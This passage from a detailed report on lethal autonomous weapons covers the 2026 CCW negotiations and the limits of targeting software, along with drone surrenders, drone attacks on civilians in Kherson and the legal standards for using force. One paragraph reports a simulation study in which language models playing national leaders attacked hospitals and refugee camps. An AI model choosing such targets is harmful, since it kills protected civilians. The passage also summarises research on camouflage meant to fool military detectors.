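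- Make sure someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.
- Confine it to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

Taken literally, the term "military objects" would exclude people, bringing the draft close to what the ICRC wants. But this limit was only something states "should" follow, and the wording was later changed.

States disagreed over the phrase "human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists Australia, Brazil, Germany, Ireland and Britain among its supporters in 2025, and Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents. Austria and Belgium preferred "meaningful" control. Russia objected that the term was subjective and had no general relation to international law. Varella reports that in March 2026 the United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. That wording would have shifted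 attention from whether people can limit an attack to whether they tried to act properly.

The adopted text reverses the earlier word order and refers to "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer clearly applies to control. A digital boundary that makes a drone turn back is a form of control, but no person exercises it at that moment. Britain supported the change for roughly this reason, arguing that human control is only one part of the wider controls an army needs. Israel thought the old order suggested continuous human control during an operation. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Docherty urged states to attach "human" to both words.

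The new order is less damaging than it may look if people set the boundary and understand what the drone will do inside it. Even the ICRC doesn't think the law requires someone to control the weapon directly throughout the attack. Whether the measures are all required matters more. The ICRC told the group that every autonomous weapon needed all of them as a minimum, though the details could vary. Canada replied that the measures should depend on the context, were not existing obligations and did not all have to be applied together. On Canada's reading, an army might decide that a tight time limit made an off switch unnecessary.

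The text's legal basis also became narrower. The December version required human judgement and control to ensure compliance with "international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law). The final version, as summarised by In den Bosch, refers to international law "applicable in armed conflict". The final wording suits the CCW, a treaty about war, but gives no protection to someone facing an armed police robot in peacetime.

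### Testing and accountability

The December draft asked states to review the legality of these weapons before deploying them and to review important changes later. It also asked them to test the weapons in realistic simulations, train operators, reduce bias in the data and counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

The version under discussion at the start of the final session also called for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, as Docherty noted, so not every change after December had weakened the text. Two days later, Chile complained that explainability no longer had the same status as the other three. Because understanding is hard to guarantee, in den Bosch had also changed a requirement that people understand the weapon into one that they *can* understand it. An army could meet the weaker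 requirement by writing a good manual, even if the people using the weapon never read it.

The December draft stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and remains with states, parties to a conflict and individuals. It required states to ensure that individuals could be held accountable, to prevent and suppress violations, and to maintain effective ways to investigate and report incidents. It also said states should give operators controls and displays they can understand.

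The final text keeps measures on responsibility and accountability. But In den Bosch reduced one paragraph, probably the one on investigations, to its "essence" in the last week to avoid interfering in states' internal matters. If so, the text still puts responsibility on people but gives governments more freedom in how they investigate who is responsible.

### How critics read the text

In den Bosch called the agreement "a monumental result", but Austria told the preparatory meeting that the agreement remained "quite below our expectations" because a few delegations had demanded major changes at the last minute. Reuters correspondent Le Poidevin reported on the day of the adoption that diplomatic sources attributed late changes and deletions to the United States and Russia. The United States had also formally approached at least six countries to seek support for its position. Nicole van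 Rooijen, head of Stop Killer Robots, also accused the two countries and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

Most critics of the compromise still wanted to use it. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations, although it didn't fully reflect the progress states had made. Norway had warned the day before the adoption that the compromise was a "razor-thin landing zone".

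Turkey's statement just before the adoption shows that a government could join the consensus while conceding little. Turkey accepted the text on the understanding that it created no new obligations, that "must" referred only to duties each state already had, and that "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. The consensus therefore strongly suggests that states can agree on a list of subjects and some careful wording, but it is weak evidence that they would all accept the same treaty.

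### The talks and the General Assembly votes

In 2016, two years into the CCW talks, states decided to set up the expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Sixth Review Conference failed to agree on international rules in December 2021, which Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* attributed partly to Russian and American opposition. Two years later, the parties gave the group the mandate that led to the September 2026 text.

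Countries that were frustrated with the CCW also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a single state can't block a resolution. The Assembly voted on autonomous weapons three years in a row:

| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the 2024 one arranged consultations in New York. In 2025 the Assembly urged CCW states to complete their elements with a view to future negotiations. Russia voted against all three resolutions. The United States supported the first two but opposed the third, which fits a senior diplomat's statement to Reuters in 2026 that the US position had hardened.

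These resolutions aren't binding, and voting for talks doesn't commit a country to a particular ban. But they suggest supporters could find a large majority for negotiations outside the CCW, though probably without some of the countries developing these weapons fastest.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group had recommended that the Seventh Review Conference endorse its text and decide by consensus how to continue. The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. States had chosen Peru's ambassador to chair the committee on autonomous weapons. Peru had already told the expert group that it wanted to keep the draft's prohibitions, legal reviews and rules on accountability.

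Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, according to Jurist. Austria had warned in September that another mandate just to discuss the subject would settle nothing. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

Russia wanted such a discussion. It had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Politico and NPR. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued the talks informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional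 guidelines.

European governments disagreed with one another. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany backed an "international instrument" without insisting on a binding protocol. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

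At 4:30 on the Saturday morning, negotiators announced a compromise. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 "elaborating" an international instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots considered the mandate diluted and said it would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

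The Swiss have a point, because the group can now draft an instrument instead of only listing what one might contain. But the same consensus rule will apply in 2028, and Russia or the United States could again refuse to be bound. So far, supporters of the two-tier approach have shown that they can get agreement on its general structure, but not that they can get a binding version.

### Where the three positions part

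Supporters of prohibition, of existing law and of a narrower ban disagree mainly about these questions:

- Can a machine tell who may lawfully be attacked, including whether a soldier is wounded or surrendering?
- What happens to people who face an armed machine and can't reason with it?
- How much time and information does a person need to have real control over an attack?
- Who can fairly answer for an unlawful killing that nobody intended or foresaw?
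- Is it wrong to let a machine decide to kill, even if it makes no mistakes?
- Would a treaty restrain the countries most likely to use these weapons?

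## Can a machine tell who may lawfully be attacked?

Software can recognise a tank fairly well in the conditions it was trained on. There seems to be no public test showing that it can tell a fighter in ordinary clothes from a civilian, or that it can weigh civilian harm against military gain. These are separate abilities with different measures of success, though people on both sides of the debate often treat them as one.

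To recognise objects, the software has to distinguish between things such as tanks and tractors. People can check its answers against pictures they have labelled. It succeeds if its error rate is known to be low in the places and weather where an army will use the weapon.

The software has to determine whether a person may lawfully be attacked at a given moment. The law protects military medics even though they wear uniforms, so a uniform alone doesn't show that someone is a lawful target. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat that person as one.

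There is no agreed set of correct answers for weighing civilian harm against military gain. In its 2003 judgment on the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Software would succeed if its decisions consistently met that standard, including in situations its makers had not foreseen.

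### Recognising objects

Researchers usually measure detection software by its average precision, which combines how many targets it finds with how many of its detections are wrong. A detection normally counts as correct only if the box the software draws around an object overlaps enough with a box drawn by a person. A score of 60 out of 100 therefore doesn't mean the software finds 60% of the targets.

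Armies seldom share footage for such tests, but *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) used 3,316 frames filmed in France and Norway. The frames showed people, cars and armoured vehicles such as the T-72 tank, sometimes partly hidden by trees or rain. The researchers tested eight families of ready-made detection software, none of it trained on military pictures. The best program scored about 30. On a stricter version of the score, no program got above 10 for small objects filmed from the air.

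The test was easier than a weapon's job in one way, because the researchers put tanks and cars in a single class called "vehicle", so a program could have got full marks without telling them apart. But it was also too strict, because some detections lost marks when the software's box left out a tank's gun barrel, which would hardly matter in battle.

A military developer could do better by training the software on the right pictures. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, measured how much this helps. They trained software to find vehicles in thermal pictures, mostly taken by drones flying 40 to 120 metres up, and then tested it on three kinds of picture:

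| Test pictures | Score without pictures from the new setting | Score after training on them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same collections as the training pictures | 63.3 | – |
| New collection, similar view | 50.8 | 67.5 |
| New collection, filmed from 5 to 20 metres | 25.6 | 52.3 |

An army that has just arrived somewhere may not have such pictures. Eker and colleagues also made artificial thermal pictures from ordinary colour ones, which raised the lowest score to about 41. All the vehicles were civilian, and nobody was trying to hide them. Human Rights Watch warned in June 2026 that data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

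A bigger model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested software that looks for small drones in thermal images. The choice of training images affected the results more than the model's size or generation. Even the best version missed over 40% of the drones, and misses were more common over cities and when a drone was about as warm as its background.

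Bad weather can also cancel out an apparent improvement. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested how well software could identify the vehicle in a picture from a list of 18 military types. The best model was right 88.5% of the time on clear pictures. The researchers then covered parts of the pictures with grey shapes. A mid-sized model's accuracy fell from 81% to about 59% when thick vertical bars hid about 80% of the picture, and to about 21% when thin streaks imitating rain hid the same amount. Real rain rarely hides so much, but many small gaps in a picture seem to reduce accuracy more than a few large ones.

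The same researchers retrained the last layer of another model on military vehicles, which raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6% to 88%. But the model kept less of that accuracy in simulated snow, an average of 36% across all amounts of snow, down from 54% before the retraining. Multiplying the figures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before the retraining and 32% after it. Tests on clear pictures alone would not have shown how little the retraining helped in snow.

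An enemy will also try to fool the software. *VFACamou* (2026) presents clothing patterns meant to hide people from drone-borne detectors while blending in to the human eye. The patterns significantly reduced detection by several programs. Such results may not always carry over to a battlefield. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) cautions that vehicle patterns designed in a simulation can be hard to use on real vehicles. Decoys are more dangerous for civilians than camouflage is, since a dummy tank can draw a weapon towards a village, whereas a pattern that hides a soldier mainly frustrates the attacker.

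The most important figure for civilians near a weapon that hunts tanks is how often it mistakes something else for a tank. Average precision combines these false alarms with missed targets, and it depends on how many targets the test pictures contain. A drone searching a valley may pass thousands of harmless objects for every tank.

### Recognising fighters

Finding people from the air has become much easier. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) describes two older detectors whose scores fell by 30% and 50% when researchers moved them from ground-level photographs to aerial ones. Software trained on aerial pictures does far better. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, report a score of about 0.93 out of 1 for finding people in thermal pictures that drones filmed from heights of 60 to 130 metres.

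But the typical person in those pictures is only 12 pixels wide and 19 high, about the size of a letter on a computer screen. That may be enough to show that someone is standing, but hardly enough to show a badge or what the person is holding. Warm pavement and vehicles can look like people at this size. When Zhang and Su put the same figure against a different background, the software's confidence score changed. A drone can fly closer to get a better picture, but if it is already diving, little time is left to use that picture.

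Some military tests don't assess whether a person is a civilian or a combatant. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, trained a small model on 1,700 drone pictures, and it scored between 0.60 and 0.70. They used seven labels, including "soldier" and "tank", but none for civilians, so the score doesn't measure how often the software would mistake a farmer for a soldier. Their thermal and night pictures were also ordinary photographs that they had recoloured.

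Adding a "civilian" label would not be enough, because whoever applies it has to know who is a civilian. Human Rights Watch points out that fighters often wear no uniform, so attackers have to judge people's intentions from their behaviour. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or mending a water pipe. An analyst who labels the video without finding out what he was doing can only guess. Software trained on those labels will repeat the analyst's wrong guesses, and a test that uses the same analyst's labels will mark those mistakes as correct.

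Data from other sources can help, but it has its own weaknesses. Human Rights Watch notes that phone masts don't give a phone's exact position and can't establish who is carrying it. Clearview AI, which Ukraine has used to identify Russian soldiers, claims to have two billion pictures from Russian social media, though Wood and colleagues consider the system's reliability unclear. Even a correct match doesn't establish whether a man may lawfully be attacked, since he may have left the army after posting the picture, or he may be a medic.

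The task is easier in a trench that holds only soldiers, though some of them may be wounded or trying to surrender.

### Twenty fighters among 1,000 people

Where fighters are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more civilians than fighters. In an invented example, a weapon scans a district of 20 fighters and 980 civilians. One detector finds 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of the civilians. A stricter one finds 70% of the fighters and flags 0.5% of the civilians.

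| Detector | Fighters flagged | Fighters missed | Civilians flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% and 5% | 19 | 1 | 49 | 72% |
| 70% and 0.5% | 14 | 6 | about 5 | 26% |

The maker of the first detector could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate, yet most of the people it flagged would be civilians. The stricter detector would still be wrong about a quarter of the time when it flagged someone. A commander who knew this could hardly claim to have no doubt that a flagged person was a lawful target.

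If half of the 1,000 people were fighters, the first detector would flag 475 fighters and 25 civilians, so only one flag in twenty would be wrong. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the army also knows roughly how many fighters and civilians are in the area.

Suppose the army wanted no more than 1% of the flags to be wrong while still finding 14 of the 20 fighters. The detector could then wrongly flag only about one civilian in 7,000. To be 95% confident that it was this accurate, testers would have to try it on about 21,000 civilians without it wrongly flagging any of them.

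A long mission adds to the risk. If the stricter detector examined everyone ten times and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 48 civilians at least once. The total would probably be lower because the detector would tend to misidentify the same people repeatedly. The makers could require several matches before an attack, but this helps less when the detector repeats its mistakes.

### Unequal errors

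An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose that half of the 980 civilians are men, and that the first detector wrongly flags 9% of the men and 1% of the women. It would flag 44 men and 5 women. The overall rate would still be 5%, but civilian men would be nine times as likely as civilian women to be flagged.

Human Rights Watch thinks something like this could happen if software learned from military records, in which most fighters are men. It also expects women to face more errors from face and voice recognition systems, which often work less well for them. So whether the bias harms men or women more may depend on what the weapon measures.

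The best-known figures on skin colour come from a test of three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from their faces. According to Human Rights Watch, the programs were wrong about light-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. For darker-skinned women, one program was wrong more than 20% of the time and the other two more than 34%.

These figures apply best to a weapon that uses a colour camera to recognise faces. They are of little use for judging one with a thermal camera, where a person appears as a patch of heat 19 pixels high with no usable face. Such a weapon could still be unfair, because it might learn to associate a kind of clothing or a neighbourhood with fighters if the people who chose its training pictures did so.

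There is less evidence on disability, but it concerns movement more directly, and a weapon could measure movement from a distance. Human Rights Watch describes a scholar's test of a model that would have used force against someone travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that the wheelchair would move forwards. With more data, the model made the same wrong prediction with higher confidence. Human Rights Watch also warns that software could mistake a shiny cane for a gun, and that a deaf person might not respond to a spoken command.

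One test doesn't establish how often this would happen, and developers might be able to correct the model by other means. But people who move unusually will be rare in most collections of training pictures, so a detector can fail badly on them with almost no effect on its average score. Testers would have to measure errors for each group separately, and no such results seem to be public for an autonomous weapon.

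### Weighing civilian harm against military gain

Software can help judge proportionality by estimating how far a blast will reach and counting the people it detects nearby. The count is likely to be too low, because a camera can't see people inside a building and a detector may also miss people in the open.

The software should therefore use different confidence thresholds for targets and bystanders. It should flag someone as a target only when its confidence is very high, but it should count even a doubtful patch of heat as a person when checking for bystanders. A single threshold for both would endanger civilians, because a low one could lead the software to attack the wrong person and a high one could lead it to miss bystanders.

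If a commander weighs civilian harm against military advantage in advance and sets a minimum distance from bystanders, much as Schmitt and Thurnher suggested, the weapon only has to detect people and measure distances.

Judging the military gain is much harder for software, because the gain depends on plans and intelligence that a drone may not have. Even with that information, the software would have to weigh civilian deaths against, say, a delayed tank column, and the law provides no formula for doing so. Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings quoted by Human Rights Watch, thought that robots handle quantities well but have limited ability to make judgements of this kind.

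Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, choose targets. Three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, played the leaders of six imaginary countries in 90 simulated air conflicts. On each of 14 turns they chose from 30 actions, ranging from diplomacy to attacks on airbases, railway stations, hospitals and refugee camps. Gemini attacked at least one purely civilian site in 16.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA in 66.7%. For attacks on sites used by civilians, including those also used by the military, average expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

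The attacks on hospitals and refugee camps mostly show failures of distinction. The law forbids attacking a hospital, whatever the military gain, unless the enemy is using it to fight. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of casualties, based on past attacks, but didn't put a value on the military gain, so the simulations couldn't test proportionality. The three models are now old, and Drinkall presents the work as a proof of concept, but the results are still a good reason not to assume that a model that can explain the law will follow it when choosing targets.

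### Compared with whom?

Soldiers also attack the wrong people, and Arkin expected machines to do better eventually. *Warfare* suggests that machines might be more open about what they have done, citing research in which up to 45% of American soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.

The figures match those from a 2006 US Army mental health survey of more than 1,700 soldiers and Marines in Iraq. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to mistreating non-combatants or damaging property unnecessarily.

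These results are bad, and actual conduct may have been worse, since people tend to understate their own misconduct. But the survey measured attitudes and abuse, not how often soldiers mistook civilians for fighters, so its percentages can't be compared with a detector's error rate.

Military crews have also misidentified targets. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. In August 2021 an American drone crew followed an aid worker's car in Kabul for hours, far longer than a soldier at a checkpoint has to decide, and still wrongly believed he was planning a bombing. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

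Such cases show that human judgement can fail disastrously, but not how often, because nobody counts the cars that crews watched and rightly left alone. No field study seems to have compared autonomous weapons with people facing the same targets. Researchers could begin by showing drone pilots and software the same recorded videos, choosing cases in which investigators later established who the people were. This would be better than comparing a laboratory score with a massacre, though it would leave out fear, tiredness and an enemy who adapts.

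A fair study would also include pilots who use the same software but make the decision themselves. They might do better than either the software or a pilot alone, or they might approve the software's mistakes. Without such a study, there is little evidence for either Arkin's prediction or the opposite one.

### What stronger AI models change

Human Rights Watch doubts that machines can read people, partly because machines lack emotions and knowledge of context and culture. Recent progress in AI has weakened that argument. In January 2025, general models that handle both pictures and text scored at most about 65 on one of the tests in *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025). Those models are now several generations old.

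A current model might well recognise that men firing rifles into the air at a wedding are celebrating. It doesn't need to feel joy to do so, just as a doctor can diagnose an illness without having had it.

However, a drone may not be able to run the best models. In the test of 18 military vehicle types, the largest model was right on 88.5% of clear pictures. The smallest, which had about a twentieth as many parameters (the numbers that a model learns), was right on 70.5%. The strongest general models are much larger than either and run in data centres. A drone could send them its video by radio, but jamming might cut the link, and if the link works, a person could watch the video and make the decision. This obstacle will probably shrink as engineers fit better models onto cheap chips.

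A stronger model can't recover what the sensor didn't record. If the picture doesn't show whether a man by the road has a bomb or a water pipe, the model can only make a better guess about what men like him usually do. It may also give a more convincing explanation for that guess. Armies would still have to find out how often the model is wrong about civilians where they plan to use it, and how it behaves when an enemy tries to deceive it.

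Stronger models may help most with proportionality. A model given the battle plan and the latest intelligence might reach the same decisions as experienced officers in most practice cases. But a drone that has been in the air for an hour would be working from an old plan unless someone could update it.

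## What happens when people face an armed machine?

Someone facing a soldier or a police officer can surrender, plead, explain or calm down, and the other person can decide not to fire. Whether any of this can prevent a machine from firing depends on whether someone is watching through its camera or, if nobody is, on what its makers designed it to detect and how it can respond. Nearly all documented encounters so far involved a remote operator, so they are better evidence of how people behave towards armed machines than of how an autonomous weapon would respond to people.

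### The duty to accept a surrender

The ban on attacking people who are *hors de combat* protects any enemy who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. DCAF, a Geneva centre for the governance of armed forces, notes that killing someone who has surrendered is a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court. People usually surrender by raising their hands, throwing away their weapons or showing a white flag. The ICRC points out that the law also forbids faking a surrender.

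Russell Buchan's *Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (2018) proposes a three-part test for surrender. The person must do something that clearly shows they are giving up, the enemy must reasonably be able to notice it in the circumstances, and the person must submit unconditionally to the enemy's authority. The second condition could work badly with autonomous weapons, because an army could benefit from buying drones that can't recognise raised hands. It might argue that nobody could reasonably have noticed the surrender.

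Armies may lawfully fire artillery shells, even though a shell can't recognise a surrender. In *Twenty seconds to comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow therefore argues that an autonomous weapon that can't reliably recognise surrender may be acceptable if its targets have only a short time to surrender between launch and impact. The comparison with a shell becomes weaker as the flight gets longer. During a twenty-minute search, a lorry driver might hear the drone, stop and climb out with raised hands, but a drone that recognises only lorries would still attack.

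Lawyers have long argued about whether soldiers on the ground can surrender to an aircraft, since its crew can't take them prisoner. During the Iraq War, American Apache pilots killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender, after receiving legal advice that people on the ground could not surrender to aircraft. In *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023), William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, two American majors who teach military law, reject that as a general rule. They compare a drone operator to a lone infantry soldier sent to collect prisoners. The operator can see that a man is standing still with his hands up, move the drone up and down to acknowledge him, and lead him to friendly lines. The drone needn't be armed, since soldiers can also surrender to an unarmed medic. Once the surrender takes effect, the captors must protect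 and feed the prisoner, which may be difficult while only a drone is with him. They must also keep their other units from shooting him on the way.

This argument depends on the operator at every step. Software could do some of the operator's work. Engineers could train it to recognise raised hands, and current AI models can read a written sign. But a small drone that explodes on impact can only break off its attack, and the next drone could still attack the man unless it is warned too. The makers would also have to decide how the weapon treats doubtful cases. If raised hands always stopped it, some enemy soldiers would fake surrender to get past, but a weapon designed to guard against that trick would kill some people who really were surrendering.

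### Soldiers who surrendered to drones and robots

Ukraine began organising surrenders in September 2022 through a project called "I Want to Live". Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte's *The “I Want to Live” Project and Technologically-Enabled Surrender* (Articles of War, 2023) explains that a Russian soldier can contact a handler by phone, website or messaging app, and that the Ukrainian military has used drones to guide soldiers who give up. The defence ministry counted 1.2 million inquiries in the first few months, but Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte found only one surrender to a drone that the ministry had confirmed with a video.

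In May 2023, a Russian soldier in Bakhmut surrendered without arranging it in advance. He was fleeing Ukrainian drones through a trench when he stopped, threw away his gun and pleaded with gestures. According to McCluskey, Dean and Voitovych, in *Ukrainians were ‘ready to eliminate’ Russian soldier before dramatic surrender, commander says*, the Ukrainian unit had a drone with explosives ready to kill him. The pilot told the Wall Street Journal that he "still felt sorry for him", and dropped a note telling the soldier to follow the drone. The public video is edited, and the prisoner gave his own account under guard, but the unit's commander confirmed the surrender.

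The pilot's pity mattered because lawyers disagree about when someone has surrendered to an aircraft. On the strictest view, the pilot could lawfully have killed the man at any time before he reached Ukrainian soldiers, and a drone programmed to follow that view would have attacked. Like the ICRC, Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, values a soldier's freedom to spare someone the law allows them to kill, and considers it central to how the law of war works.

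In July 2025, Ukraine's Third Separate Assault Brigade attacked a Russian position in the Kharkiv region with aerial drones and with ground robots carrying anti-tank mines. A pilot several miles away controlled the machines. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* reports that, as another robot approached a wrecked dugout, the Russians wrote on cardboard that they wanted to surrender. The Ukrainians saw the sign through a drone and guided the two survivors to their lines. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko's *‘Robots don’t bleed’* reports that the robot unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, boasted that nobody had fired a shot, although the attack used exploding drones and mines. Zinkevych thinks that a human must always make the final decision, partly because software might confuse friend and foe.

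Press reports can make armed machines sound more independent than they are. In January 2026, three Russians surrendered to a Droid TW-7.62, a ground robot with a machine gun. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* called it an "autonomous combat machine", while Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers* described the same model as remotely operated. The confusion is understandable because the robot has software that detects and tracks targets, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Droid TW 7.62 UGV Helps Repel Russian Assault*. But none of these accounts suggests that software decided to accept the surrender.

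Some soldiers don't know they are facing a machine. Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026) describes Russians near Huliaipole who heard a machine gun and surrendered. The gun was on a robot, but Ukrainian soldiers right behind it covered the Russians with their weapons and took them prisoner.

UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Units Forced Over 100 Russian Soldiers to Surrender This Winter* gives the total for the winter of 2025–26. In several of those cases, operators kept the soldiers in view and directed them until ground troops arrived. These accounts come mostly from the Ukrainian armed forces and a robot manufacturer, which have good reasons to publicise their successes. Accounts of the first such surrender also conflict. The brigade dates it to July 2025, but Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*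 dates the likely first surrender to a remotely piloted ground vehicle to January 2026. Surrendering to a piloted drone can work, but it is unclear how often it does, because nobody seems to have counted the soldiers whom drones killed while they were trying to surrender.

### Civilians under American drones in Pakistan

Civilians have nothing to surrender, and they often can't tell whether a drone's crew is interested in them. Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law's *Living Under Drones* (2012) examined what this was like in north-west Pakistan, where the United States was carrying out strikes with remotely piloted drones. It draws on more than 130 interviews with people including 69 from North Waziristan who had witnessed strikes or surveillance, survived a strike or had relatives among the victims.

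People described hiding indoors, sleeping badly and jumping at loud noises. One father compared the drones to mosquitoes because he could hear them even when he couldn't see them. A Pakistani psychiatrist spoke of "anticipatory anxiety", constant worry about a future threat the person can't control. Some people avoided gatherings, including the councils that settle tribal disputes, because they thought a group might attract an attack. Drones had sometimes struck the same place twice in quick succession, so neighbours were afraid to help the wounded, and one humanitarian organisation made its workers wait six hours before going to help.

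In *Ethical and methodological issues in assessing drones' civilian impacts in Pakistan* (Good Authority, 2014), C. Christine Fair of Georgetown University criticised the research. Reprieve, a charity that campaigned against the strikes, had first proposed the study, and its Pakistani partner had found most of the witnesses, whom the researchers met in cities outside the tribal areas. Fair also objected that people in Waziristan were living with Taliban violence and Pakistani air raids, so their trauma could have had several causes. She added that American drones mostly flew too high for people to hear.

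Fair is right that such a sample can't establish how common these symptoms were, or how much of the fear came from drones. Her point about the noise is less convincing. David Rohde, an American journalist whom the Taliban held in the region for months, also described the buzz of a distant propeller as a constant reminder of death. He wrote that nobody on the ground could tell whom the drones were tracking. An autonomous weapon could increase that uncertainty, since even its operator might not know whom it would attack.

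### Kherson

The Ukrainian city of Kherson lies across the Dnipro river from Russian positions. From June 2024, Russian forces increasingly attacked its residents with small quadcopters that drop grenades and mines. Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) draws on interviews with 59 people, including 36 survivors and witnesses, and an analysis of 83 videos from Telegram channels linked to the Russian military. It documents at least 45 strikes that appeared to target civilians or civilian property deliberately.

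In September 2024, a drone followed Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old mother of two, for nearly 300 metres as she cycled to an appointment. It then dropped a munition that injured her neck, leg and rib. The drone's footage shows her swerving across the road to get away. Other drones attacked buses, ambulances, food shops and people repairing the water supply.

Kherson's city council counted at least 30 civilians killed and 483 injured by drones between 1 May and 16 December 2024. In the suburb of Antonivka, the population fell from 4,570 to 2,300 between May and December. According to Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Drones to Target Civilians in Alarming Development* (2025), drone attacks caused 70% of the civilian casualties that United Nations monitors recorded in Kherson. In May 2025, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity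 with these drones (Zabrisky, *The UN confirmed what I saw in Kherson*, 2025).

The council's figures come from one side of the war, and nobody could check every attack. But the evidence that the attacks were deliberate is strong because much of it comes from the attackers, whose Telegram videos show what the operators could see. In eight cases, the videos support what witnesses told Human Rights Watch. Russia didn't reply to a letter summarising the findings.

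Human control allows for mercy, but these attacks show that it doesn't protect civilians when the person in control wants to kill them. The pilots had live video, control over the weapon and time to change their minds, and they chose to attack a woman on a bicycle. The pilot in Bakhmut had the same kind of control and used it to spare an enemy soldier.

Autonomous drones could make a campaign like this easier to run. The Telegram channels published maps of "red zones" and warned that Russian forces would target any moving vehicle there. An operator would give an autonomous weapon roughly the same information, an area and a type of object. A commander could then carry out the threat without finding pilots willing to chase ambulances. If the operator instead loaded a profile for tanks and the software worked, the drone would ignore a cyclist. A person decides whether civilians are targets with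 either kind of drone, but an autonomous one has no pilot who could still refuse after seeing who is there.

### Why a machine would struggle to police people

Under the rules for police, a killing violates the right to life unless it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine would have serious difficulty meeting each of these conditions.

To judge whether force is necessary, an officer has to decide whether someone is a real threat. Software that finds guns in a video may misread a face or a tone of voice. The machine's presence may also change the person's behavior. Someone who doesn't know how to act around a robot may freeze or panic, and the software may mistake that fear for aggression. Tests on recordings of people facing human officers wouldn't reveal this problem, because those people were reacting to someone they could understand.

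Officers consider a suspect's background, mental state and demands when deciding how much force is proportionate, according to Human Rights Watch. A machine's makers could set strict limits on its use of force, but they would have to do so before knowing whom it would face.

Lethal force is a last resort only if the police have tried other means or couldn't have done so. UN principles encourage training in persuasion, negotiation and mediation, and in April 2025 Human Rights Watch thought it unlikely that a weapon would be able to defuse a standoff as well as a person. That part of the argument has weakened now that AI systems can hold fluent spoken conversations, but a negotiator also makes promises. A man with a knife may put it down because an officer promises that nobody will shoot. If a robot made that promise, he would have to believe that it could keep it.

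Arkin's point that a robot needn't shoot to protect itself applies to policing too. It is a good reason to send a robot towards a dangerous suspect before sending an officer, but not to arm the robot.

### Protests and the fear of attending them

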